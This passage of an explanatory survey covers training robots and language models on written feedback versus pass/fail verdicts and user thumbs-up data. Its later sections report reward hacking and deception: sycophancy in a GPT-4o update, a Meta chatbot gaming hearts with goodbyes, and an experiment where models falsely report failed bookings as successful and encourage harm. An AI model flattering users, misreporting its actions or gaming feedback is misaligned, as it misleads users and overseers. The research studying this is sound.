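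*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes another way to combine choices with words. People watch two complete attempts by a robot and compare them on several qualities, which they can name themselves. Someone might write "speed" and choose the first attempt, then write "gentleness" and choose the second. Each answer is still a choice between two options, but it applies to one named quality, so the person doesn't have to merge conflicting judgements into one. A single reward model learns from all the answers, with the quality's name as part of its input.

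### Correcting a robot in words

Corrections in ordinary language can also change which features a robot pays attention to. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a system called FLEX for this purpose. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model edits the robot's list of relevant features in three steps:

1. It adds the distance to the laptop, if the list doesn't already cover it.
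2. It generalizes the new feature to all electronic devices, because the user's likely concern is damage from spills.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each remaining feature. The second step depends on the reason for the correction, which a bare "no" would leave out. Once the robot infers that reason, it can avoid a phone the first time it sees one.

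The researchers tested FLEX on seven kinds of navigation problem, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

Twelve people then used FLEX and the two single-edit systems in a simulation of a robot arm. They used each system for a different task, such as carrying coffee past electronics or a lit candle past paper, in an order that varied between participants. At each of five stages, participants saw the robot's path next to the ideal one and typed a correction. The objects changed between stages. Participants rated FLEX higher than the adding system for understanding their intent (p = 0.006), performing the task (p = 0.035) and avoiding unintended consequences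 (p = 0.047). The difference between FLEX and the removing system was significant only for understanding intent (p = 0.031). Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

Every system in the study received typed corrections, so the study compares ways of interpreting language, not language with yes/no feedback. The participants also worked towards a preference the researchers had chosen and could see the correct path, whereas people at home would have to notice for themselves what was wrong.

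FLEX also discards some of what people say. It treats "Stay even further away from the laptop" as a statement about which feature matters and ignores "even further", so it loses the size of the mistake, as happens with a "no". FLEX also works less well for unusual preferences, because a language model guesses the reason for a correction from common sense. If someone wants the robot to avoid a laptop only because it is borrowed, the robot may also avoid every phone and calculator in the house.

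## Training runs on language models: verdicts against written feedback

In most recent experiments that compare the two, language models learn more from written feedback than from pass/fail verdicts. How much more they learn depends heavily on how the training method uses the words. Researchers can control these experiments better than the studies of free-form speech, because they can train the same model on the same problems and change only the feedback.

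### Why a model learns slowly from pass or fail

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. For mathematics and coding problems, a program can check the finished answer and return 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for learning from such verdicts, has the model answer each question several times. It then compares each verdict with the average for the group. In the version used by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the advantage of every token in answer i is

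A = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the verdict on answer i and G is the number of answers. If two programs out of eight pass their tests, the average is 0.25, so every token in a passing program gets +0.75 and every token in a failing one gets −0.25. A failing program of 500 tokens may contain a single wrong character, but all 500 tokens get the same penalty. The model can separate the good tokens from the bad one only over many attempts, as the good ones also turn up in programs that pass.

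If all eight programs fail, each advantage is 0 − 0 = 0 and the model learns nothing. This is common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, trained models on 738 mathematics problems that one of the models had failed to solve in 512 attempts per problem. Training with GRPO did not change the models' test scores at all.

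### Self-distillation: rereading an answer with the feedback in view

Hübotter and colleagues' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), gives each token its own advantage. It relies on the fact that a language model can often spot a mistake once it has read an error message. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. A program tests each answer and returns feedback, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it.
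3. The same model receives the question again with the feedback added. It does not write a new answer, but calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the old one.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the feedback raised its probability, and less likely if the feedback lowered it.

The researchers call the model with the feedback in view the "self-teacher" and the model without it the "student". The advantage of a possible token ŷ at position t of answer i is

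A = log [π(ŷ | x, f_i, y_i,<t) / π(ŷ | x, y_i,<t)]

where x is the question, f_i the feedback and y_i,<t the part of the answer before position t.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)" and gets the feedback "Don't include n." Suppose the student gave the plus sign after "n" a probability of 90% and the self-teacher gives it 10%. The plus sign's advantage is then ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. If the probability of a closing bracket at the same point rises from 5% to 85%, the bracket's advantage is ln(0.85/0.05) = +2.8. The probabilities of earlier tokens in the function barely change, so their advantages are near zero. The update therefore makes the mistake (the plus sign) less likely and the correction (the bracket) more likely. The size of each advantage shows how much the feedback changed a token's probability,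 not how serious the mistake was.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems. Feedback during training came from some of each problem's tests, and they measured accuracy on the full set. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

### How much of the gain came from the error messages

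The 7.6-point gap between SDPO and GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because SDPO also uses verdicts differently. If any attempt at a problem passes, SDPO shows it to the self-teacher as a sample solution. Hübotter and colleagues tested written feedback and sample solutions separately over 60 training steps.

| What the self-teacher sees besides the question | Accuracy after training |
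|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own passing answers | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt it is judging | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, although GRPO's 41.2% comes from a slightly longer run. A pass/fail verdict is enough to identify the model's own passing answers, so the fairest estimate of what the messages added is the 5.7 points between 42.6% and 48.3%. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a verdict, SDPO still averaged 70.2% against 66.6% for GRPO, so learning from verdicts is slow partly because of the algorithm.

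Written messages matter most when there is no passing answer to show the model. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model separately on each of nine problems so hard that 64 attempts by the original model had less than a 3% chance of including a correct one. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation in which the model saw its past feedback. GRPO could not have started learning until an attempt succeeded.

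SDPO requires a model that understands the feedback. It beat GRPO by a large margin with the bigger Qwen3 models and by a small margin with the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO with an older model of 1.5 billion parameters.

### Verdict only, wrong verdict, corrupted diagnosis and full feedback

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what written feedback contributes. It adds this feedback to GRPO only when a model fails all eight of its attempts at a mathematics problem. GPT-4o then describes the earliest mistake and lists steps for fixing it, under instructions not to reveal the answer. The model being trained makes eight new attempts with this feedback in view, and may get one more round if those fail too.

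If only some of the new attempts pass, GRPO can compare them as usual. If all of them pass, GRPO would again find no difference within the group, so MulFeRL compares the new successes with the earlier failures. If the feedback leads to no correct answer, it produces no update.

The researchers trained two models this way and tested them on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. They then gave the trained models one round of feedback and let them try again. In the "wrong verdict" condition, the feedback explained the opposite of the true verdict. In the "corrupted diagnosis" condition, the explanation of the mistake was false.

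| Feedback before the new attempt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback and no new attempt | 46.3% | 68.4% |
| Verdict only | 47.3% | 69.1% |
| Wrong verdict, with explanation | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Corrupted diagnosis | 44.8% | 67.0% |
| Full written feedback | 51.7% | 72.1% |

A bare verdict improved the scores by at most about one point, while full feedback improved them by about four to five. Both models did worse with false explanations than with no feedback, so they were responding to the content of the feedback and not merely to more text or another try.

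This table shows how well models use feedback after training, but not how well they learn from it. Li and colleagues also trained versions of the models that received only a verdict after a failed group. When training and testing used the same kind of feedback, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.1% with verdicts and 51.7% with full feedback. This 8.6-point gap reflects both the training and the better hints that the full-feedback model received during the test. The effect of training is clearer when every model receives only a verdict at test time.

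| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.4% | 62.7% |
| MulFeRL with verdicts only | 43.1% | 64.4% |
| MulFeRL with full written feedback | 47.3% | 69.1% |

Training with full feedback instead of verdicts therefore added more than four points for each model, about half of the nine-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B. The extra attempts that MulFeRL allows after a failure can't explain this gain, because the version with verdicts allowed them too.

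GPT-4o may also have passed on some of its own knowledge of mathematics. To check this, Li and colleagues had an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B write the feedback during training. The resulting model scored 65.6% when tested without feedback, compared with 68.4% for the model trained on GPT-4o's feedback and 61.2% for GRPO. More than half of the gain remained, even though the only outside information in the copy's feedback was that every attempt had failed. A model can thus get more from a "no" if it first works out what went wrong, because the explanation helps it apply what it already knows.

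### Getting the benefit into the first answer

Users usually want a good answer on the first try. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a model can learn to use criticism without improving its first answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer, read a critique by a much larger model and answer again. When GRPO rewarded both answers, first-answer accuracy on one type of logic puzzle was 35.2%, slightly below the 37.3% from GRPO with no critiques.

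The two proposed remedies are self-distillation and feedback modelling. In self-distillation, the model learns to give its improved second answer when it sees only the original question. SDPO instead has the model rescore its first answer, without writing a second. In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the critique of its own answer.

The self-distillation method calculates each second answer's advantage by subtracting the average score of the first answers from its score. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct and, after the critiques, all eight second answers are. Each second answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the method subtracted the average score of the second answers instead, each advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from its most successful critiques.

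| First-answer result | GRPO, no critiques | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, scored from 1 to 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

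Song and colleagues then replaced each critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or its opposite. The self-distillation method did clearly worse with these verdicts than with the critiques, both on the liar puzzles and in mathematics. For plain GRPO on the liar puzzles, the change made little difference to first answers, which the critiques had hardly improved.

The gains were far larger for puzzles than for mathematics. Song and colleagues say this is because the test puzzles were much like the training puzzles, so a lesson from one applied directly to the next.

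Other researchers have not always found such large gains. In Li and colleagues' experiments, feedback modelling and SDPO both scored about the same as GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, feedback modelling scored 39.1%, SDPO 38.8% and GRPO 39.6%. With Qwen3-4B, the scores were 62.8%, 61.5% and 61.2%. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests of SDPO, accuracy fell when the self-teacher was shown the attempt it was judging and rose when it was shown a passing answer. Li and colleagues' version showed the attempt but not a passing answer, which may have put SDPO at a disadvantage. Even so, written feedback does not guarantee a better model.

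### Where self-distillation falls short

Agrawal and colleagues identify two reasons why a student may not benefit from a better self-teacher. One is that a small step towards the self-teacher can make the student worse. They prove this with a choice among three answers, and the table gives a similar example with invented numbers. The SDPO step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raised to the power 0.1, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

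| Answer | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 69% | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48.6% | 54.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 30% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The self-teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so SDPO sharply cuts the student's probability of giving it. Rescaling then spreads the lost probability over the other two answers, and the bad one gets a large share. Further steps would eventually bring the student up to the self-teacher's level if the self-teacher stayed fixed, but in most self-distillation it changes along with the student. Agrawal and colleagues' alternative, DistIL, avoids the problem by moving each probability directly towards the self-teacher's, here by a tenth of the distance.

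SDPO's other weakness is that it corrects a mistake only where the feedback changes the probabilities. A proof may fail because a choice in its second line causes an error in the tenth. If the self-teacher's probabilities differ from the student's only in the tenth line, SDPO will adjust that line but not the earlier choice. In a two-step example, Agrawal and colleagues prove that this kind of update gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while one that also adjusts the earlier choice reaches 2/5. DistIL therefore adds a term that assigns later disagreements to the tokens that led to them.

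In practice, these weaknesses lowered SDPO's scores only modestly. On the programming problems, DistIL solved 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%, so most of DistIL's lead over GRPO did not depend on fixing the weaknesses. On science questions with Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1%, SDPO 73.0% and the better version of GRPO 71.1%.

### A score and a correction from the same reply

A person using an AI assistant gives feedback without setting out to teach. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains an assistant on its users' ordinary replies. After each reply, a second language model acts as a judge and looks for two things.

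The judge first scores the assistant's last action as +1, −1 or 0, by majority over several votes. Thanks count in the assistant's favour, and a repeated request counts against it. The judge then decides whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if so, rewrites it as a short hint. For example, "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "You should have checked the file first" also produces a hint.

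The score works as in GRPO, with one number for the whole response. The hint works much as in SDPO: the assistant's model rereads its own response with the hint in view, and the changes in token probabilities guide the update. By default, training gives the two parts equal weight:

Loss = Loss(score) + Loss(correction)

A poor hint can change some tokens' probabilities drastically and make training unstable. The system therefore considers several versions of a hint and picks the one that least changes the set of most likely tokens. It also caps how much any token's probability can change.

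To test the system, Wang and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B play three users who wanted help with schoolwork. A student wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never stated these preferences in their opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first response met the user's preference in three sessions in a row, so lower numbers are better.

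| What the assistant learns from | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and correction | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Correction only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes kept in memory (Mem0), with no training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

This is close to half of the experiment missing from the study of the collecting game. The users could say anything, but a program controlled how much of it reached the learner. Discarding the corrections set the learner back about four sessions with a shared model and six with separate ones. The experiment can't show how people would behave if they could only click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because these users always wrote full replies.

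With the shared model, learning from corrections alone took about twice as long as learning from scores alone. Wang and colleagues point out that every reply the judge assesses produces a score, while only some contain a correction. The choice of preferences probably also made learning from scores easier, because a simple rule could check each one. A response counted as machine-written if it had features such as bold text or numbered lists, and grading counted as too brief if it had fewer than 100 tokens. An assistant can find such a rule by trying different styles and seeing which ones users accept. A preference that applied only in certain circumstances would be harder to learn from scores.

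Whether corrections helped also depended on how the system used them. With a larger model and randomly chosen hints, the combined method needed 16.1 sessions, compared with 15.8 for scores alone. Choosing the hints by overlap reduced this to 12.5. For separate users, the combined method only tied with Mem0, which stores notes about a user and adds them to later prompts.

Wang and colleagues also tested more frequent verdicts by adding the judge's score for each step to the verdict on the final result when training agents for long tasks. The success rate rose from 19% to 25% for an agent using software tools on mathematics problems, and from 31% to 33% for one operating a computer screen. Both results fit the theoretical case for judging every step.

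### Graders that learn from written critiques

No program can check whether a short story is good, and an expert can't read every story a model writes during training. One solution is to train a reward model, an automatic grader that imitates the expert. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) examined whether written critiques improve such a grader. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Larger Claude models stood in for the expert, writing a critique and giving a score for each piece of work.

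The main danger is over-optimization, in which the model learns to produce work that the grader scores highly but the expert dislikes. In Ye and Benton's procedure, training pauses periodically, the expert critiques the model's latest work, and the grader learns from the critiques before training resumes. The table shows each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

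| How the grader received the expert's judgement | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in its prompt, based on the critiques | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Further training on the critiques | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

Putting guidance from the critiques in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B a great deal but didn't help Haiku 4.5, which did at least as well with only the expert's instructions. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance on how to grade. Using written feedback to update the grader's weights still helped Haiku 4.5, and required about a tenth as many expert judgements as training on the expert directly.

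They also trained a Qwen3-8B grader on the expert's scores without the critiques. After every update, over-optimization set in within 200 steps, while graders trained on critiques held up much longer. The scores were out of 100, so they already showed how good or bad a story was. The critiques must have added something else, such as which parts of a story worked and why. However, part of the advantage may come from the graders trained on critiques writing out their reasoning first, while the grader trained on scores produced a number directly.

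In another version, the grader learned from critiques without scores and did as well as one that learned from both, so scores added little once critiques were available. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the differences between methods were larger than those between repeated runs.

### Programs and models in place of human teachers

The feedback in all of these comparisons came from software tests, worked solutions or other language models, not from human teachers. All of these sources can provide feedback on thousands of attempts. When Ye and Benton trained a story grader, even their lightest schedule required 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. A person who spent five minutes on each critique would need 250 hours for the first batch alone.

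People also write different feedback from GPT-4o, which was instructed to always identify the earliest mistake and list the steps to fix it. A model taught by the teachers in the collecting game would get many more remarks like "Good job" and fewer diagnoses, so its gain from written feedback would probably be smaller.

Li and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often written feedback could be wrong and still help a model revise an answer as much as a bare verdict that is always right. Qwen3-4B scored 72.1% with full feedback, 66.2% with feedback that explained a wrong verdict, and 69.1% with a correct bare verdict. If the effects simply average out, written feedback could be wrong about half the time for Qwen3-4B and about 56% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B.

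Errors in written feedback would matter more where nothing else checks the answers. In MulFeRL's training, a program verifies every new attempt, so a misleading comment can waste attempts but can't lead the model to count a wrong answer as correct. An assistant that learns from its user's replies has no such check, so a mistaken correction goes straight into the next update.

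## Deployed products: thumbs-up and thumbs-down as training data

When a chatbot user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company can use that click to train the next version of the model. Meta and OpenAI have both described models, trained partly on such reactions, that pleased users but were worse in other ways. This is partly because a click doesn't show what the user liked, but some of the problem would remain even if every user wrote a paragraph instead.

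### Training on good and bad labels

Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply. Many training methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), instead need someone to compare two replies to the same request, which users of a product seldom do. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. The method draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

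For a request x and a reply y, the method first calculates how much more likely training has made the reply:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on the label:

- Good reply: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- Bad reply: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply it does so, and the two λs set the weight of good and bad labels. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own replies, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. Training pushes r above z₀ for good replies and below it for bad ones. If the model makes a good reply more likely only through overall drift, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the model therefore has to learn what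 makes a reply good. It can learn this only from how liked replies differ from disliked ones, and that difference may be flattery.

The loss changes fastest when r is close to z₀. With β = 0.1, a reply whose r is 40 away from z₀ affects the model about a fourteenth as much as one at z₀. Under KTO, a thumbs-up therefore has little effect if training has already made the reply very unlikely. This helps when the user clicked the wrong button, but it also means the model learns little when the user was right about an unusual reply.

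KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems, against 40.0% for DPO. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. However, the researchers made most of the labels by splitting comparisons between two replies, so "bad" often meant only "the worse of the two". The results show that a model can learn well from two values, but they don't show that users' thumbs are good labels.

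Researchers still use KTO. For example, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Meta and OpenAI describe a different approach for their products, in which users' reactions supply one of several rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

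*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this approach, as applied to Meta's AI chatbot. Users could put a heart on a reply, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

The researchers counted every reply without a heart as a "no", so nearly all the negative labels came from users who gave no feedback. A signal that is positive once in a thousand replies carries at most 0.011 bits per reply, by the entropy formula in the section on theory. The researchers partly made up for this by using many replies and by raising the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. The reward model's average score correlated closely with the real rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot (r = 0.95).

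Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned each user to one of the three, with at least a million prompts per chatbot.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
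| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbots that got more hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

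Early in the project, the researchers had also tested whether a reward model can learn as well from separate labels as from paired replies. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking replies than one trained on the pairs. However, the labels in this test came from direct comparisons of replies, not from users' heart reactions.

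### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI does not claim that the thumbs ratings alone caused the problem.

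Adding a reward can have this effect even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs make up 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Changing the weight reverses what the model learns, even though each signal still scores the replies the same way.

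The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the launch, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on separate groups of users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

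The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

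OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on that measure, so the tests were poorly suited to catching it.

### What the thumb left out

Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job and open a café. The assistant warmly replies that the idea is brilliant and gives correct figures for the rent. A thumbs-up could be for the accuracy, the tone or the agreement, and training will make all three more likely. Of the four omissions, target and reason matter most here. Size also matters, because a thumbs-down counts the same for a clumsy sentence as for dangerous advice.

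More thumbs would help only if the three qualities sometimes varied independently, as with size and colour in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. Meta's reward model gave high scores to emotional language and farewells but was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. We would expect this if the model had learned to reward the wrong quality because users gave no reasons for their feedback. But we would also expect it if users gave hearts specifically to reward warmth.

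A user who wrote "thanks, the rent figures were what I needed" would make clear what was useful about the reply. But few users give feedback, and some cannot tell whether a reply was good. Written feedback alone would not fix either problem.

### Who responds, and what they can judge

People who rate replies may want different things from people who don't. Suppose 90% of users prefer frank replies and give a thumbs-up to one in a thousand of the replies they like, while the other 10% prefer flattery and give a thumbs-up to one in fifty. If every user sees the same number of replies they like, the second group supplies 69% of the thumbs-up. At Meta, hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the reward model learned mostly from those.

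Written praise has a similar bias. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large public collections of chatbot conversations. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one of the collections, many of these requests came from users who were trying to get past the model's safety training and praised it when it complied.

Second, users may approve of a reply that misleads them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a program to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have already adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where the assistant seemed to have distorted a user's actions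 or moral judgements, and users in those conversations often expressed regret. Users apparently rated the assistant lower when they recognized the harm, and someone with a false belief usually can't recognize it.

Asking these users for an explanation would not have helped much. In a separate set of conversations, users who had come to believe in conspiracies wrote remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The ratings are limited evidence because each covered a whole conversation and nobody rated an alternative reply. People who have such conversations may also give a thumbs-up more readily than other users.

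### Models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on approval does when nothing else changes. They started with a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had it act as a therapist, a booking assistant, an adviser on risky choices and a partner for political discussion. The conversations started from about 128,000 different openings.

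Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on both sets with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

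In the therapy role, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful advice. When only 2% would, the model learned to identify those users from notes about their character and gave the rest appropriate advice. It could also use an arbitrary clue, such as whether a user liked red or blue. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to work out the type of user during the conversation. In this setting, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of those with users who did not.

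Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they were three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations helped in some roles, but the booking assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, much as OpenAI's tests had looked good before its launch.

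Williams and colleagues designed some of their users to reward harm, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can develop, but it doesn't measure how common it would be in a real product. The experiment also did not test written feedback. In the booking role, at least, written feedback would not have helped, because a user who wrongly thinks the flight is booked will write "thank you".

### Learning from what users write and do next

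Users often explain in their next message which part of a reply they object to and how to fix it, which a thumbs-down leaves out. In the 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. To test whether the content of this feedback helps in training, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite replies that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained smaller models on the new replies. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations from the WildChat collection.

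| Training | Short test questions (MT-Bench) | Longer, harder requests (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO, with praise as good and complaints as bad | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Replies rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Replies rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, because the same stronger model wrote both sets of replies. Showing that model the complaint improved results on short questions and worsened them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in the harder requests, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. The weak result for KTO may partly reflect bad labels, since the program that classified messages as praise, complaint or neither was right only 55% of the time on the hand-labelled conversations.

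Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with self-distillation, using each user's next message as the feedback. They used 14,000 real conversations, whereas OpenClaw-RL's test of personalization relied on simulated users. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general test of helpfulness. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers did not train a model on the same messages reduced to good or bad, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from what the messages said.

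A company can also train a model on what users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its autocomplete model, and reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions while users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative and the amount of coding was the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). In that case, the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which a yes/no signal can teach well.

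Cursor also retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions, with a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Users' actions may be harder to misread than heart reactions, but the agent still learned to exploit them, avoiding penalties by issuing broken commands and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing.

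### What a comparison group would add

OpenAI's account establishes that a model with several changes became more sycophantic and that the company's checks did not stop the launch. It can't show how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed. Measuring that would require at least one more version of the model with every change except that reward, and preferably another with only that reward.

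Meta's experiment did include such versions, so the extra hearts and goodbyes can be attributed to the reward for hearts. The experiment does not show whether a more detailed signal would have prevented the goodbyes, because all three chatbots learned from the same kind of reaction.

A comparison group is also not enough if the experiment measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test compared versions of the model and correctly showed that users liked the new one, but it did not adequately measure whether the model was flattering them.

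A company could measure the effect of leaving out reasons by adapting the three-way comparison suggested for the collecting game. It would randomly assign some users to give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and others to also choose from a short list of reasons, such as "accurate", "friendly" and "agrees with me". It would then train one model on each group's feedback and a third on the second group's thumbs without the reasons. People who can check the facts would have to judge the results, since users' own ratings might reward flattery again.
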